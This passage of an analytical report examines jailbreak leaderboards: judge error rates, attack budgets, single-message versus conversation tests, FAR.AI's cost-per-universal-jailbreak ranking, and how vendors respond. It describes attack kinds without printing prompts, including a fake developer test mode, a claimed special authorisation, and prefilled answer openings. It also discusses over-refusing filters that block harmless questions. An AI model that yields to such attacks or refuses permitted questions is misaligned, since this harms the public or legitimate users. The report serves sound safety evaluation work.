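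Their alternative estimates how the chance of success varies between requests. If ASR@n is the share of requests broken within n tries, the predicted share within a larger number N is

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

where α is an exponent estimated from the small test. The larger it is, the faster the remaining requests fall. If 60% of requests fall within 100 tries and α is 0.5, about 87% should fall within 1,000. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, this method reduced the average error at 1,000 tries from 12.0 points to 1.7.

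The method assumes independent tries. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, notes that near-identical prompts, varied prompts and adaptive attacks produce different curves as the budget grows. It advises against combining single-try, repeated-try and conversation results into one curve unless the attacks, judges and sampling rules are the same.

### Eight attacks and three judges

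Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the judge and the budget matter. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using the same fifty AdvBench requests for each. They scored the results with three judges:

- The keyword judge counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success.
- The classifier gives each response a risk score, which it learned from human preferences between pairs of answers.
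- The rubric judge is a larger model, Qwen3 30B, with written instructions to check whether a response refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

The table combines their results for the three models, giving 150 cases per attack.

| Kind of attack | Keyword judge | Classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Refinement by a second model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
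| Rewriting by the target model | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Optimised suffix | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Genetic search | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Harmful examples before the request | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

Translation is the most successful attack according to the keyword judge and the classifier, but the least successful according to the rubric judge. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's 50 final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those responses contained neither a refusal nor any help, so the rubric judge was probably closer to the truth on this attack. But the rubric judge wasn't always stricter. It found 56 successes for fictional scenarios, where the classifier found none. Without independent human labels, the study can't establish which was right.

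A second experiment compared two attacks on Vicuna under two sets of budgets. At first, the rewriting attack ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while the fictional-scenario attack got one response per request. Rewriting led by 64% to 32% under the rubric judge. The researchers then cut rewriting to one search of up to five rounds and gave the fictional scenario five responses per request, and the fictional scenario led by 66% to 16%. Rewriting now had fewer starting points as well as fewer tries, so the reversal can't be attributed to the number of tries alone.

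In a third experiment, Llama 2 received each request 100 times, unchanged. None of the judges had found a success when the model answered each request once. With 100 responses per request, the success rate was 100% under the keyword judge, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric judge. One author read the responses informally and put the rate at about 42%. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text.

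More tries give the attack more chances to work, but they also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, if errors are independent, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses would count about 39.5% of requests as broken after 50 tries each, even if no response was harmful.

The study used Llama 2 and Vicuna, which date from 2023. The researchers did not repeat the full experiment or test the differences for statistical significance. The judge, Qwen3 30B, also helped run two of the attacks, so it was not fully independent.

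The reported reversals are in the order of attacks, whereas a league table ranks models. When the published results are averaged over the eight attacks, the models rank in the same order under every judge.

| Model | Keyword judge | Classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 15% | 10% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74% | 18% | 23% |
| Vicuna 7B | 87% | 28% | 47% |

This is somewhat reassuring for tables that average over many attacks, but a table based on one attack is less reliable. In the attack where a second model refined the prompts, the classifier counted 30 successes out of 50 on Llama 2, the most of the three models, while the rubric judge counted four, the fewest. Cisco's 2025 test of DeepSeek R1 also relied on a single attack.

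### When a judge makes different mistakes on different models

Giving every model the same judge doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If a is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge labels as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successes.

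In their example, half of the attacks on each of two models actually succeed, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. On model A, the judge correctly flags 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. On model B, it flags 90% and 30%, which gives a measured rate of 60%. A table would show a 14-point gap between two equally safe models, and collecting more responses would only make the gap look more certain.

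Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured the problem on a larger scale by comparing automated judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from four open models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, many judges did little better than chance. When the requests were plain, one judge correctly classified 45% of responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample left out most easy refusals. Accuracy over a whole test would be higher, but mistakes on flagged responses are the ones that inflate a success rate. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported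 rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false positives.

The evidence on model rankings is more reassuring. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compared a keyword judge with GPT-4o mini across 79 models. The keyword judge reported more successes, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean an identical order. Choosing a different judge is therefore unlikely to move a model from the top of a table to the bottom. It matters more for models ranked close together, since a correlation of 0.87 across 79 models corresponds to a typical shift of about 12 places (the root-mean-square difference, ignoring ties).

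Errors like these could make it easier for vendors to improve a score. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. A vendor might therefore lower its measured success rate by changing how its model phrases an answer, without changing the help it gives. This supports the premise that improving a score can be easier than improving resistance, though it doesn't show that any vendor has done this.

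The list of requests can also be invalid because some of them are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included questions about using adult dating apps and about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Between 31% and 52% of the requests counted as successes without any jailbreak, depending on the model. Of ten requests about political activities, they thought only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model can therefore rank higher on a list like this by refusing harmless questions.

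### One message or a conversation

Conley and Chang published the most direct evidence that test conditions can change how current commercial models rank. In May 2026, they reported results for 15 closed models: five from Anthropic, four from OpenAI, three from Amazon, one from Google, and one from xAI that counts as two because it was tested in two modes. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also made a total of 6,986 attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt to the model's answers. The table shows nine of the 15, in order of their single-prompt results.

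| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Single-message attacks succeeded much more often against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite than against Gemini 3 Pro, but in conversations Nova had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models and Gemini had the second highest. Sampling error can't explain a reversal of that size. Smaller differences need more caution, because each model's roughly 466 conversational attacks came from only about 97 conversations, and attacks within one conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together.

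The cause of the reversals is less clear. A conversation gives the attacker more chances, which could explain why Gemini's rate rose but not why all three Amazon models' rates fell. The two tests also sorted their prompts into different categories, so the subject matter may have contributed. Conley and Chang deliberately included prompts with high success rates and warn that the models' ranking could change in a new run. They tested the models without the filters and instructions that a company might add to a finished product.

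Turning on reasoning mode in Grok 4.1 Fast reduced the conversational success rate from 88.3% to 43.5%. A league table with a single row for the model could report either figure.

Cisco has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells AI security products, and evidence that models' built-in safeguards fail in long conversations helps it sell them. IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025) reports that Cisco used its own AI Defense tool for an earlier study of open models, in which Cisco says conversational attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single messages. An independent replication would therefore be useful, though the Amazon results don't fit a simple sales pitch that conversations are always more dangerous.

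### Reporting many settings instead of one

Maple and colleagues, who want testers to report results across many settings of each attack, propose two summary measures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure shows how far the best setting is from the average:

(best success rate − mean success rate) ÷ best success rate

Union Coverage is the share of requests broken by at least one setting.

One test used 100 HarmBench requests to compare nine settings of an attack in which a second model refines the prompt. On Mistral-7B, the best setting succeeded 69% of the time and the average was 39.7%. The sensitivity measure, which is the gap between those rates divided by the best rate, was 0.425. Union Coverage, the share of requests broken by at least one setting, was 88%. A vendor that fixed only the weaknesses found by the best setting would have missed 19 requests that other settings broke.

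The strongest objection Maple and colleagues consider is that attackers will use the setting that works best, so its success rate is the right one to report. They agree that this rate should be reported, but reply that an attacker can also switch settings between requests.

Their measures still depend on which settings the tester includes. They tried 36 settings of an attack that teaches the model a cipher. On Mistral-7B, the best success rate was 81%, the mean was 15.9% and the sensitivity measure was 0.80. Most of the settings hardly ever worked. If only the six most successful settings had been included, the mean would have been 65.7% and the sensitivity measure 0.19. In those six, the "cipher" left every letter unchanged, so they tested something closer to a plain request preceded by examples. Union Coverage was 100% over the full set, but using 36 settings also gives the attack 36 tries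 at each request. Two testers could compare their Union Coverage only if they had used the same settings.

The choice of attack also changed which of two models was easier to break. Refined prompts, at the best setting, succeeded 75% of the time against Qwen3-0.6B and 69% against Mistral-7B. The cipher attack succeeded 52% of the time against Qwen and 81% against Mistral. Reporting more settings of either attack alone would not have revealed this reversal.

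### What has to stay the same

A rank reflects a model's resistance only if every model faces the same genuinely harmful requests, the same kinds of attack and the same limit on attempts. An adaptive attack will send different prompts to different models, but it should follow the same search procedure and stopping rule. The tester must define success the same way for every model and check the judge's error rates separately for each one. The table should also state each model's settings and filters, and whether they match what customers get.

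These conditions rule out most comparisons between tables. For example, Gray Swan, 0DIN and FAR.AI each score models in a different unit, so a vendor could rank higher on one table than on another without any of the three being wrong. The conditions also rule out most comparisons between a vendor's own test result and a rival's published score.

Even when a table tests every model the same way, its makers must choose whether to score the model alone or the whole service. Some vendors suspend accounts that send many harmful requests, while anyone who downloads an open model can keep trying indefinitely. Giving both kinds of model 100 tries fairly compares how they respond to the same attack, but it leaves out account suspension, which protects only the closed model. A buyer who cares about misuse of the whole service would need a test in which the vendor can suspend the attacker's account.

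## A ranking by the cost of an attack

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard ranks models by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak. It is the best documented of the current tables, and outsiders can check much of the arithmetic that Timm and colleagues published with it. FAR.AI used the same requests, attacks and judge for every model, which avoids the worst comparison problems. It also tested 1,500 attacks, whereas Cisco's DeepSeek test used one. The difficulty is interpreting the results for the two models FAR.AI failed to break.

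### How the search works

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 combinations that software assembled at random and another 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses).

FAR.AI tried the combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests ask for specific technical information without giving a purpose, and half openly state a harmful aim. Two outside experts reviewed each technical request, though they agreed less often about chemistry and explosives. When FAR.AI asked the four models to classify the requests without answering them, Grok 4.5 rated one as safe, and the models either rated all the others as harmful or blocked them. This list is therefore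 much less likely to penalise a model for answering harmless questions than the one Chouldechova and colleagues examined.

Running every combination on every request would have taken more than two million prompts, so FAR.AI used three stages for each model and area:

1. Try the combination on eight requests, and continue if at least four succeed.
2. Try it on 24 new requests, and continue if at least 12 succeed.
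3. Try it on all 72 requests in the area, and count it as a universal jailbreak if at least 54 succeed (75%).

A short first stage could discard good attacks by bad luck. Suppose a combination works on 75% of requests in general. The probability that it succeeds on three or fewer of the first eight is

0.25⁸ + 8(0.75)(0.25⁷) + 28(0.75²)(0.25⁶) + 56(0.75³)(0.25⁵) ≈ 0.027

The first stage would miss such a combination about 3% of the time, and the second about 0.2%. The screening saves a lot of money and misses few such combinations.

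### Two models that broke and two that did not

The table gives the main results. The modelled costs are ranges over the areas where FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak, or lower bounds where it found none.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Headline cost per find | Modelled cost with screening | Modelled cost without screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
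| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–206 | $719–954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–581 | $1,900–6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

A combination counts once in the first two columns if it is universal in at least one area. For random combinations, the 95% Wilson intervals are 5.0–8.0% for Grok, 1.1–2.8% for Gemini, and 0–0.4% each for Claude and GPT. These three ranges do not overlap.

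The counts understate the effect of expert guidance, because the expert's pool was half the size. The share of universal combinations rose from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. One person chose all 500, so another expert might have had quite different results. But the expert's combinations did best in the same areas as the random ones (a correlation of 0.93), which suggests they exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

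The two tiers disappear in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. A buyer concerned only about biological weapons therefore learns nothing from the overall ranking by cost. In Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the notes to a podcast interview, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says this is because vendors started with biology and because dangerous requests are easier to separate from legitimate ones in biology than in chemistry.

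### What the $58 buys

FAR.AI calculated the headline cost as an average, dividing what it spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that the random search cost about $3,650 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and ten near-copies of one idea are less useful than ten different ideas. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who tries combinations in random order, screens each on eight requests, confirms the survivors on a total of 103, and stops at the first success. The cost is roughly

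price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before a success × correction for near-copies

The simple average and the modelled cost of an attack can differ widely. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives the cost of breaking Grok's cyber safeguards as $24, which appears to be the simple average for that area. The modelled cost in the full report is $206.

The $58 is the average cost of finding an attack that works in at least one of the five areas. Neither figure is the price of a weapon, although *Инструкция по созданию ядерной бомбы за 58 долларов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report whose title means "Instructions for building a nuclear bomb for 58 dollars", presents the $58 as one. FAR.AI's announcement is also misleading, because it describes $58 as enough for an attack that extracted harmful information in every area. In the full results, no universal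 jailbreak for Grok 4.5 covered biology.

FAR.AI checked whether the answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Cognitive Revolution cites a study from ETH Zurich in which jailbreaking reduced a model's accuracy by up to 92%, and later work from Anthropic in which newer models lost almost no accuracy. Given the later work, it isn't safe to assume that jailbroken answers are useless, but that work doesn't show that the ones FAR.AI collected were correct.

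The cost is also for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. It excludes the time needed to build that software and the risk that a vendor closes the attacker's account. Timm and colleagues accept that, for anyone without their tools, the figures show only relative difficulty, not a price.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak nobody found

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol there were no finds to divide by. Timm and colleagues instead used the "rule of three", a standard way to interpret a run of failures. If a random combination has probability r of being universal, the probability of finding none in 1,000 is

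(1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e^(−1000r)

This falls to 5% when r is about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 334 combinations on average to find one that worked. Multiplying 334 by the cost of testing each combination gives the lower bound.

The bound depends on how much FAR.AI tested as well as on the models. If it had tried 2,000 combinations against the same safeguards without success, the bound would have doubled. Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200, but this is a bound on average spending, and some attackers would succeed for less. At a success rate of 3 in 1,000, about one in ten would succeed within the first $1,420.

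A larger problem with the comparison between tiers is that screening reduces the modelled cost of breaking Grok and Gemini by a factor of between about 5 and 11, but leaves the bound for the other two models at $14,200. Under the published formula, that bound should fall too, because an attacker who screens sends about eight requests per combination, instead of 103, against a model that resists nearly everything.

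The $14,200 figure is plausible for an attacker who skips the screen, because it works out to about 41 cents per attempt. For an attacker who screens, it would require each attempt to cost more than $5, which is hard to believe when FAR.AI's random search on Grok cost less than 10 cents per attempt. At 41 cents per attempt, the bound with screening would be only about $1,100.

The test therefore doesn't establish that costs vary "over a hundredfold". That figure compares a simple average for Grok with a modelled bound for the strongest models. If neither attacker screens, the bound is 15 to 20 times Grok's cost and about 2 to 7 times Gemini's. The real gap could be far larger, since nobody knows how far the top two models' costs exceed the bound.

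The thousand combinations are also clustered, because FAR.AI spread them across 23 core techniques, with about 43 for each. If results within each cluster were correlated at just 0.1, the thousand would provide only as much information as about 190 independent combinations, and the $14,200 bound would fall to about $2,700. FAR.AI's correction for near-copies cannot account for this clustering, because it compares successful combinations and there were none.

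Timm and colleagues tested how much the costs depend on their settings. When they changed the number of requests in the first screen, Grok's median cost across the five areas ranged from $122 to $925, and Gemini's from $285 to $3,300. Grok was always the cheapest to break and Gemini the second cheapest. The order also stayed the same when they changed the 75% threshold or the confirmation test.

The labels are less stable than the order of the ranking. FAR.AI calls safeguards weak if they cost less than $500 to break and strong if they cost more than $5,000. It rates Gemini's cyber safeguards "moderate" against an attacker who screens ($581) and "strong" against one who doesn't ($6,200), so a vendor's category could change because the tester assumed a less efficient attacker.

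### A judge that misses successes

FAR.AI's judge was GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, which scored each response for compliance, relevance and how much of an expected list of harmful details it contained. A response had to pass all three tests. Five members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 responses by hand. After a review of disagreements, the judge agreed with them 89% of the time. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks and missed 23.6% of successful ones. (The reviewers rechecked only the disagreements, so their review could reduce the error rates but not raise them.)

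Because the judge misses some successes, the 75% threshold is stricter than it appears. Under Chouldechova and colleagues' formula, with these error rates, a combination would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. That estimate is probably too high, because FAR.AI deliberately chose similar numbers of judged successes and failures for the Grok and Gemini part of its sample. In that part, 28% of the responses the judge had marked as failures were actually successful. If the same share applies to a combination that scores 75%, its true success rate is about 80%.

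These errors strengthen the conclusion about Grok and Gemini. The judge rarely marks a failed attack as successful, so it is very unlikely to have done so on dozens of the 72 requests. It also misses some successful attacks, so FAR.AI probably undercounted the universal jailbreaks for both models.

The results for the top tier are less secure. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only one of the four ranked models in the hand-labelled sample, which used older models from the other vendors (Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5). The reviewers ultimately counted none of the 200 random responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 100 from each, as successful jailbreaks. This supports the view that those two models were hard to break, but it leaves no successes from which to calculate a miss rate. Timm and colleagues state that the judge's error rates don't affect comparisons between models, but they could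 compare miss rates only for Gemini (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%).

Cognitive Revolution explains that OpenAI trains its models to give partial answers that omit the dangerous details. The missing rate matters because these answers are harder to judge than plain refusals.

### Differences in the test conditions

FAR.AI tested Gemini in the week of 29 June and the other three ranked models in the week of 13 July. It limited Gemini's responses to 8,192 tokens, Grok's to 30,000 and the other two models' to 128,000. The shorter limit could only have helped Gemini, by cutting off harmful text, and fewer than one response in a thousand may have been cut off.

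The models also had different reasoning settings, which control how much they deliberate before answering. Grok and Gemini ran at their highest setting, while FAR.AI screened Claude and GPT at medium. Timm and colleagues consider the lower setting a handicap for the top tier, because they expect more reasoning to make a model harder to jailbreak. *AI reasoning models that can 'think' are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks* (Nolan, 2025) reports on research from Anthropic, Oxford and Stanford that suggests the opposite. But in Cisco's tests of Grok 4.1 Fast, turning reasoning on roughly halved the success of conversational attacks. The effect probably depends on the model and the attack, but it would have to be enormous to explain the difference between 385 universal jailbreaks and none.

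The most important limit is that every attack was static. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because running them across so many requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues note that static attacks tend to stop making progress against the best-defended models, while adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against them. The test therefore gives the least information about the models at the top of the ranking. Rankings can also change once an attacker responds to the model, as Conley and Chang showed by comparing single messages with conversations.

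A universal jailbreak may exist even if testers have found none, as the one AI Frontiers reported for GPT-5.6 Sol shows. Gleave estimated in Cognitive Revolution that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. By late 2025, Davies's team needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse and 10 minutes to get other harmful content. Hours of expert work measure effort that FAR.AI's dollar figures leave out, but the number of hours depends heavily on the expert.

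### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the table with a pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets version 1.0 if no listed kind of static attack, in any known or easily discovered form, can reliably make it give detailed help in the five areas. Timm and colleagues recommend meeting the standard with several layers of defence, including monitors that check the model's internal activity as well as its text.

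A vendor that fails the test has not matched defences its competitors already use. Passing doesn't mean that a model is secure, because 1,500 failed attacks leave most of the possible ones untested.

The standard has no matching test for over-refusal. When no jailbreak was used, Anthropic's systems blocked all 360 harmful requests before Claude Fable 5 could generate a response. Filters this strict can also block harmless questions. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated it as a biology question and switched him to another Claude model. One anecdote doesn't show how common this is, but a vendor could raise its score by widening its filters without a penalty in FAR.AI's ranking for blocking harmless questions.

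Some vendors also knew FAR.AI's work before the leaderboard existed. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, an earlier FAR.AI update, describes how its findings led OpenAI and Google to make fixes to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such earlier reports could give a vendor a head start on a test by the same team, but they evidently did not prevent a poor result for Google.

### How much of the ranking holds up

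The division into two tiers is well supported for static attacks, except in biology. It appears in both the random and the expert pools, and none of the differences in test conditions plausibly explains it. Gemini's lead over Grok is also fairly secure, because Gemini had fewer universal jailbreaks in both pools and cost more to break under every setting FAR.AI tried.

The data don't support ranking either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol above the other, because both resisted all 1,500 combinations and have the same lower bound. Their vendors also can't improve on zero successful attacks. Until FAR.AI adds harder attacks, the table gives them a reason to maintain their models' resistance but not to increase it.

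Newer models have since replaced some of those in the July table. FAR.AI said it would update the leaderboard with each major release, and Gleave promised a section for open models, which his team has always broken within a few hours. In November 2026, Gray Swan published results for two newer models. In its chemical weapons test, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks a later Grok, version 4.7, third. Neither publisher uses FAR.AI's attacks or its unit of cost, so these results can't show how much Google or SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, has improved since July. But because the $58 figure is for an earlier Grok, a buyer choosing a model in December should not treat it as the cost of breaking the current one.

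## Whether vendors respond to published results

A public ranking can change what vendors do only if they value a better place in it. There is little evidence that they do, because vendors rarely explain why they changed a safeguard, and a change that follows a bad result may have other causes.

### A simple model of the decision

A better place might bring a vendor more sales, public contracts, less pressure from regulators and kinder press coverage. Let V be the total value of those gains, and let q be the amount by which a fix raises the vendor's chance of getting the better place. If the vendor cares only about the table, a fix is worth its cost C when

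q × V > C

If several fixes pass this test, the vendor gains most from the one with the largest surplus, q × V − C. If a broad improvement and a narrow fix lower the attack success rate equally and readers can't tell them apart, the vendor should choose the cheaper one.

An example with invented numbers shows how noise affects the choice. Suppose attacks succeed 35% of the time on each of two rival models, and finishing ahead in the table is worth $4 million to one of the vendors. That vendor can spend $1.5 million to lower its model's rate to 30% against attacks in general, or $200,000 to lower it to 30% only against the kinds of attack in the table. The rival changes nothing, each model is tested on its own random requests, and a tie counts as half a win.

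| Requests per model | Chance of finishing ahead after either fix | Value of the fix | Surplus from broad improvement | Surplus from narrow fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | $0.8m | −$0.7m | $0.6m |
| 500 | 95% | $1.8m | $0.3m | $1.6m |
| Unlimited | 100% | $2.0m | $0.5m | $1.8m |

Without a fix, the vendor has an even chance of finishing ahead, so a fix can add at most 50 percentage points to that chance, worth $2 million. In a fifty-request test, a fix adds only about 20 points, worth $800,000. At that reward, the broad improvement loses money but the narrow fix is still profitable. Noise reduces the reward for both by the same amount, so the broad improvement, which costs more, becomes unprofitable first.

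A larger test makes the broad improvement profitable, but the narrow fix is still more profitable. The vendor would prefer the broad improvement only if it earned or saved at least $1.3 million more than the narrow fix in some other way, such as by preventing misuse that leads to lawsuits, or if the testers used attacks that the narrow fix doesn't stop.

Small tests still reward large improvements. Suppose attacks work on a vendor's model 60% of the time and on its rival's 45% of the time. The vendor has about a 6% chance of finishing ahead in a fifty-request test. If it cuts the attack success rate on its model to 30%, that chance rises to about 94%, and the improvement is worth about $3.5 million at the same stakes.

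V is the hardest number to find in practice. It could be negative for a vendor whose customers dislike refusals more than they worry about misuse.

### What vendors say they fixed

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, counts public responses to outside testing. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models. Of these, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

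The researchers judged that 179 findings met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86.0%), they found no specific and proportionate response from the company. They counted a response only if the company publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly credited the finding.

The 86% therefore measures how often outsiders could find no attributed response. It may include problems that vendors fixed silently or whose fixes only the tester described. Vendors have some reason to keep quiet about jailbreak fixes in particular, since a detailed account of a new filter could help attackers get around it. If vendors had silently fixed half of the 154 problems, the true response rate would be 57%. The study can't show whether they silently fixed about that many or almost none.

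Even the 25 documented responses don't prove that the evaluations caused the changes. A company might credit an outside tester with finding a weakness that its own staff already planned to fix. The most recent findings were only about three months old when the study came out, so some responses may still have been in progress.

The Belfer Center study's overall figure doesn't separate rankings from other reports, so the effect of rankings could be larger or smaller than the average for all evaluations. A ranking may attract more press coverage than a technical report, which would increase the pressure on a vendor, but a rank by itself gives the vendor's engineers little information about what to fix.

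The researchers also looked for effects on policy and documented some uptake for 40 of the 211 findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action. For most of the period, then, a vendor had little reason to expect a government to force it to act on a bad result. The study contrasts this with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, which have established oversight bodies, and recommends formal rules for how companies respond and for checking that they have fixed the problem.

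These results are consistent with a June 2025 blog post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, which argues that companies' own test results are unlikely to have much effect on their safeguards in practice. The post is only indirect evidence about league tables, because it concerns dangerous-capability tests that companies report themselves, where a vendor faces no public comparison with its rivals.

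### DeepSeek since January 2025

DeepSeek had more reason than most vendors to respond to bad publicity, because its R1 model came last of six in Cisco's widely reported test. Sixteen months later, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much newer model. It refused every harmful request that the testers made plainly, so DeepSeek had evidently given it some refusal training. But three simple attacks succeeded on between 98% and 100% of requests in every subject area, as Pelrine reports:

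- A prompt that simulated a developer test mode with no restrictions worked on 100% of requests and took about 15 minutes of effort.
- An invented user with special authorisation worked on 99.6% and took about 45 minutes to develop.
- Text inserted at the start of the model's answer, as if it had already rated the request as safe, worked on 99.6% and took about 150 minutes.

Someone had already shared the test-mode prompt on social media as an attack on the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro. DeepSeek either hadn't tried to patch it or had failed, although Timm and colleagues expected vendors to patch widely shared prompts. The bad publicity of 2025 therefore seems to have produced neither the real resistance that supporters of rankings hope for nor the easy fix that critics expect.

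Part of the explanation may be that DeepSeek releases open weights, which anyone can download and run without filters. DeepSeek can't patch downloaded copies, so it gets less protection from each dollar it spends on safeguards than a vendor that keeps its model on its own servers.

FAR.AI attacked V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official service, so DeepSeek could have added a filter for a known prompt. It could also have trained the new model to resist the prompt before release. Open weights may explain why DeepSeek had little incentive to take these steps, but they didn't prevent it from doing so.

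DeepSeek's customers may also value a model that rarely refuses. Fireworks AI, which offers access to DeepSeek's model, advertises in *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* that a later version, V4-Pro, recorded no refusals in 840 security tasks. V4-Pro's cost per successful task was half that of the highest-scoring model in the comparison. The two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had the worst results per dollar.

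Those tasks involved real flaws in real software, which defenders as well as attackers need to study, so attempting them is not the same as failing a jailbreak test. But a refusal costs money for a security company that pays by the task. DeepSeek could lose some of these customers while moving up a jailbreak table if tighter safeguards made its model refuse such work.

Some comparisons also make DeepSeek's weakness look modest. Ubicloud, a cloud company, compared four models on public test sets, including HarmBench and JailbreakBench. V4-Pro scored 93.5 on jailbreaks, while the other three scored between 99.5 and 100. It came last, but a buyer reading only that column would have no idea that a fifteen-minute attack could get past its safeguards almost every time. (Some of the other columns had very small samples. Ubicloud had expanded one set of privacy tests from five prompts to 25.)

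DeepSeek's record shows that a bad public result isn't always enough to make a vendor secure its models. It is weaker evidence of how hard DeepSeek tried, because the company may have strengthened V4-Pro against attacks that FAR.AI didn't use. The 2025 and 2026 tests also used different attacks, so comparing their success rates can't measure DeepSeek's progress.

### A response that a jailbreak table would miss

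Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer of open models, made a substantial change a few months after a critical government evaluation. In July 2026, US and UK government testers examined its Kimi K3 model. According to NIST, the US standards agency, K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyber exploits. K3 was less capable than the leading US models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable US models.

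Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’*, reports that despite the finding, Moonshot made the weights public within about a week of the assessment, so anyone could run K3 on their own computers without the safeguards of a hosted service.

In October, Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyber-related material from the training data. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own cyber test, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor.

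Removing training data suits an open model better than adding refusals, because someone who downloads the weights can train away the refusals but would probably find it harder to teach the model what it never learned. The change did not make the model resistant to jailbreaks, however. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% when they wrote the opening of its answer.

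A table that counts compliance would rank K3.1 Pro near the bottom and would not reflect Moonshot's work to limit what the model can do. If Moonshot had cared mainly about its rank, blocking that short piece of opening text on its own service would have helped more.

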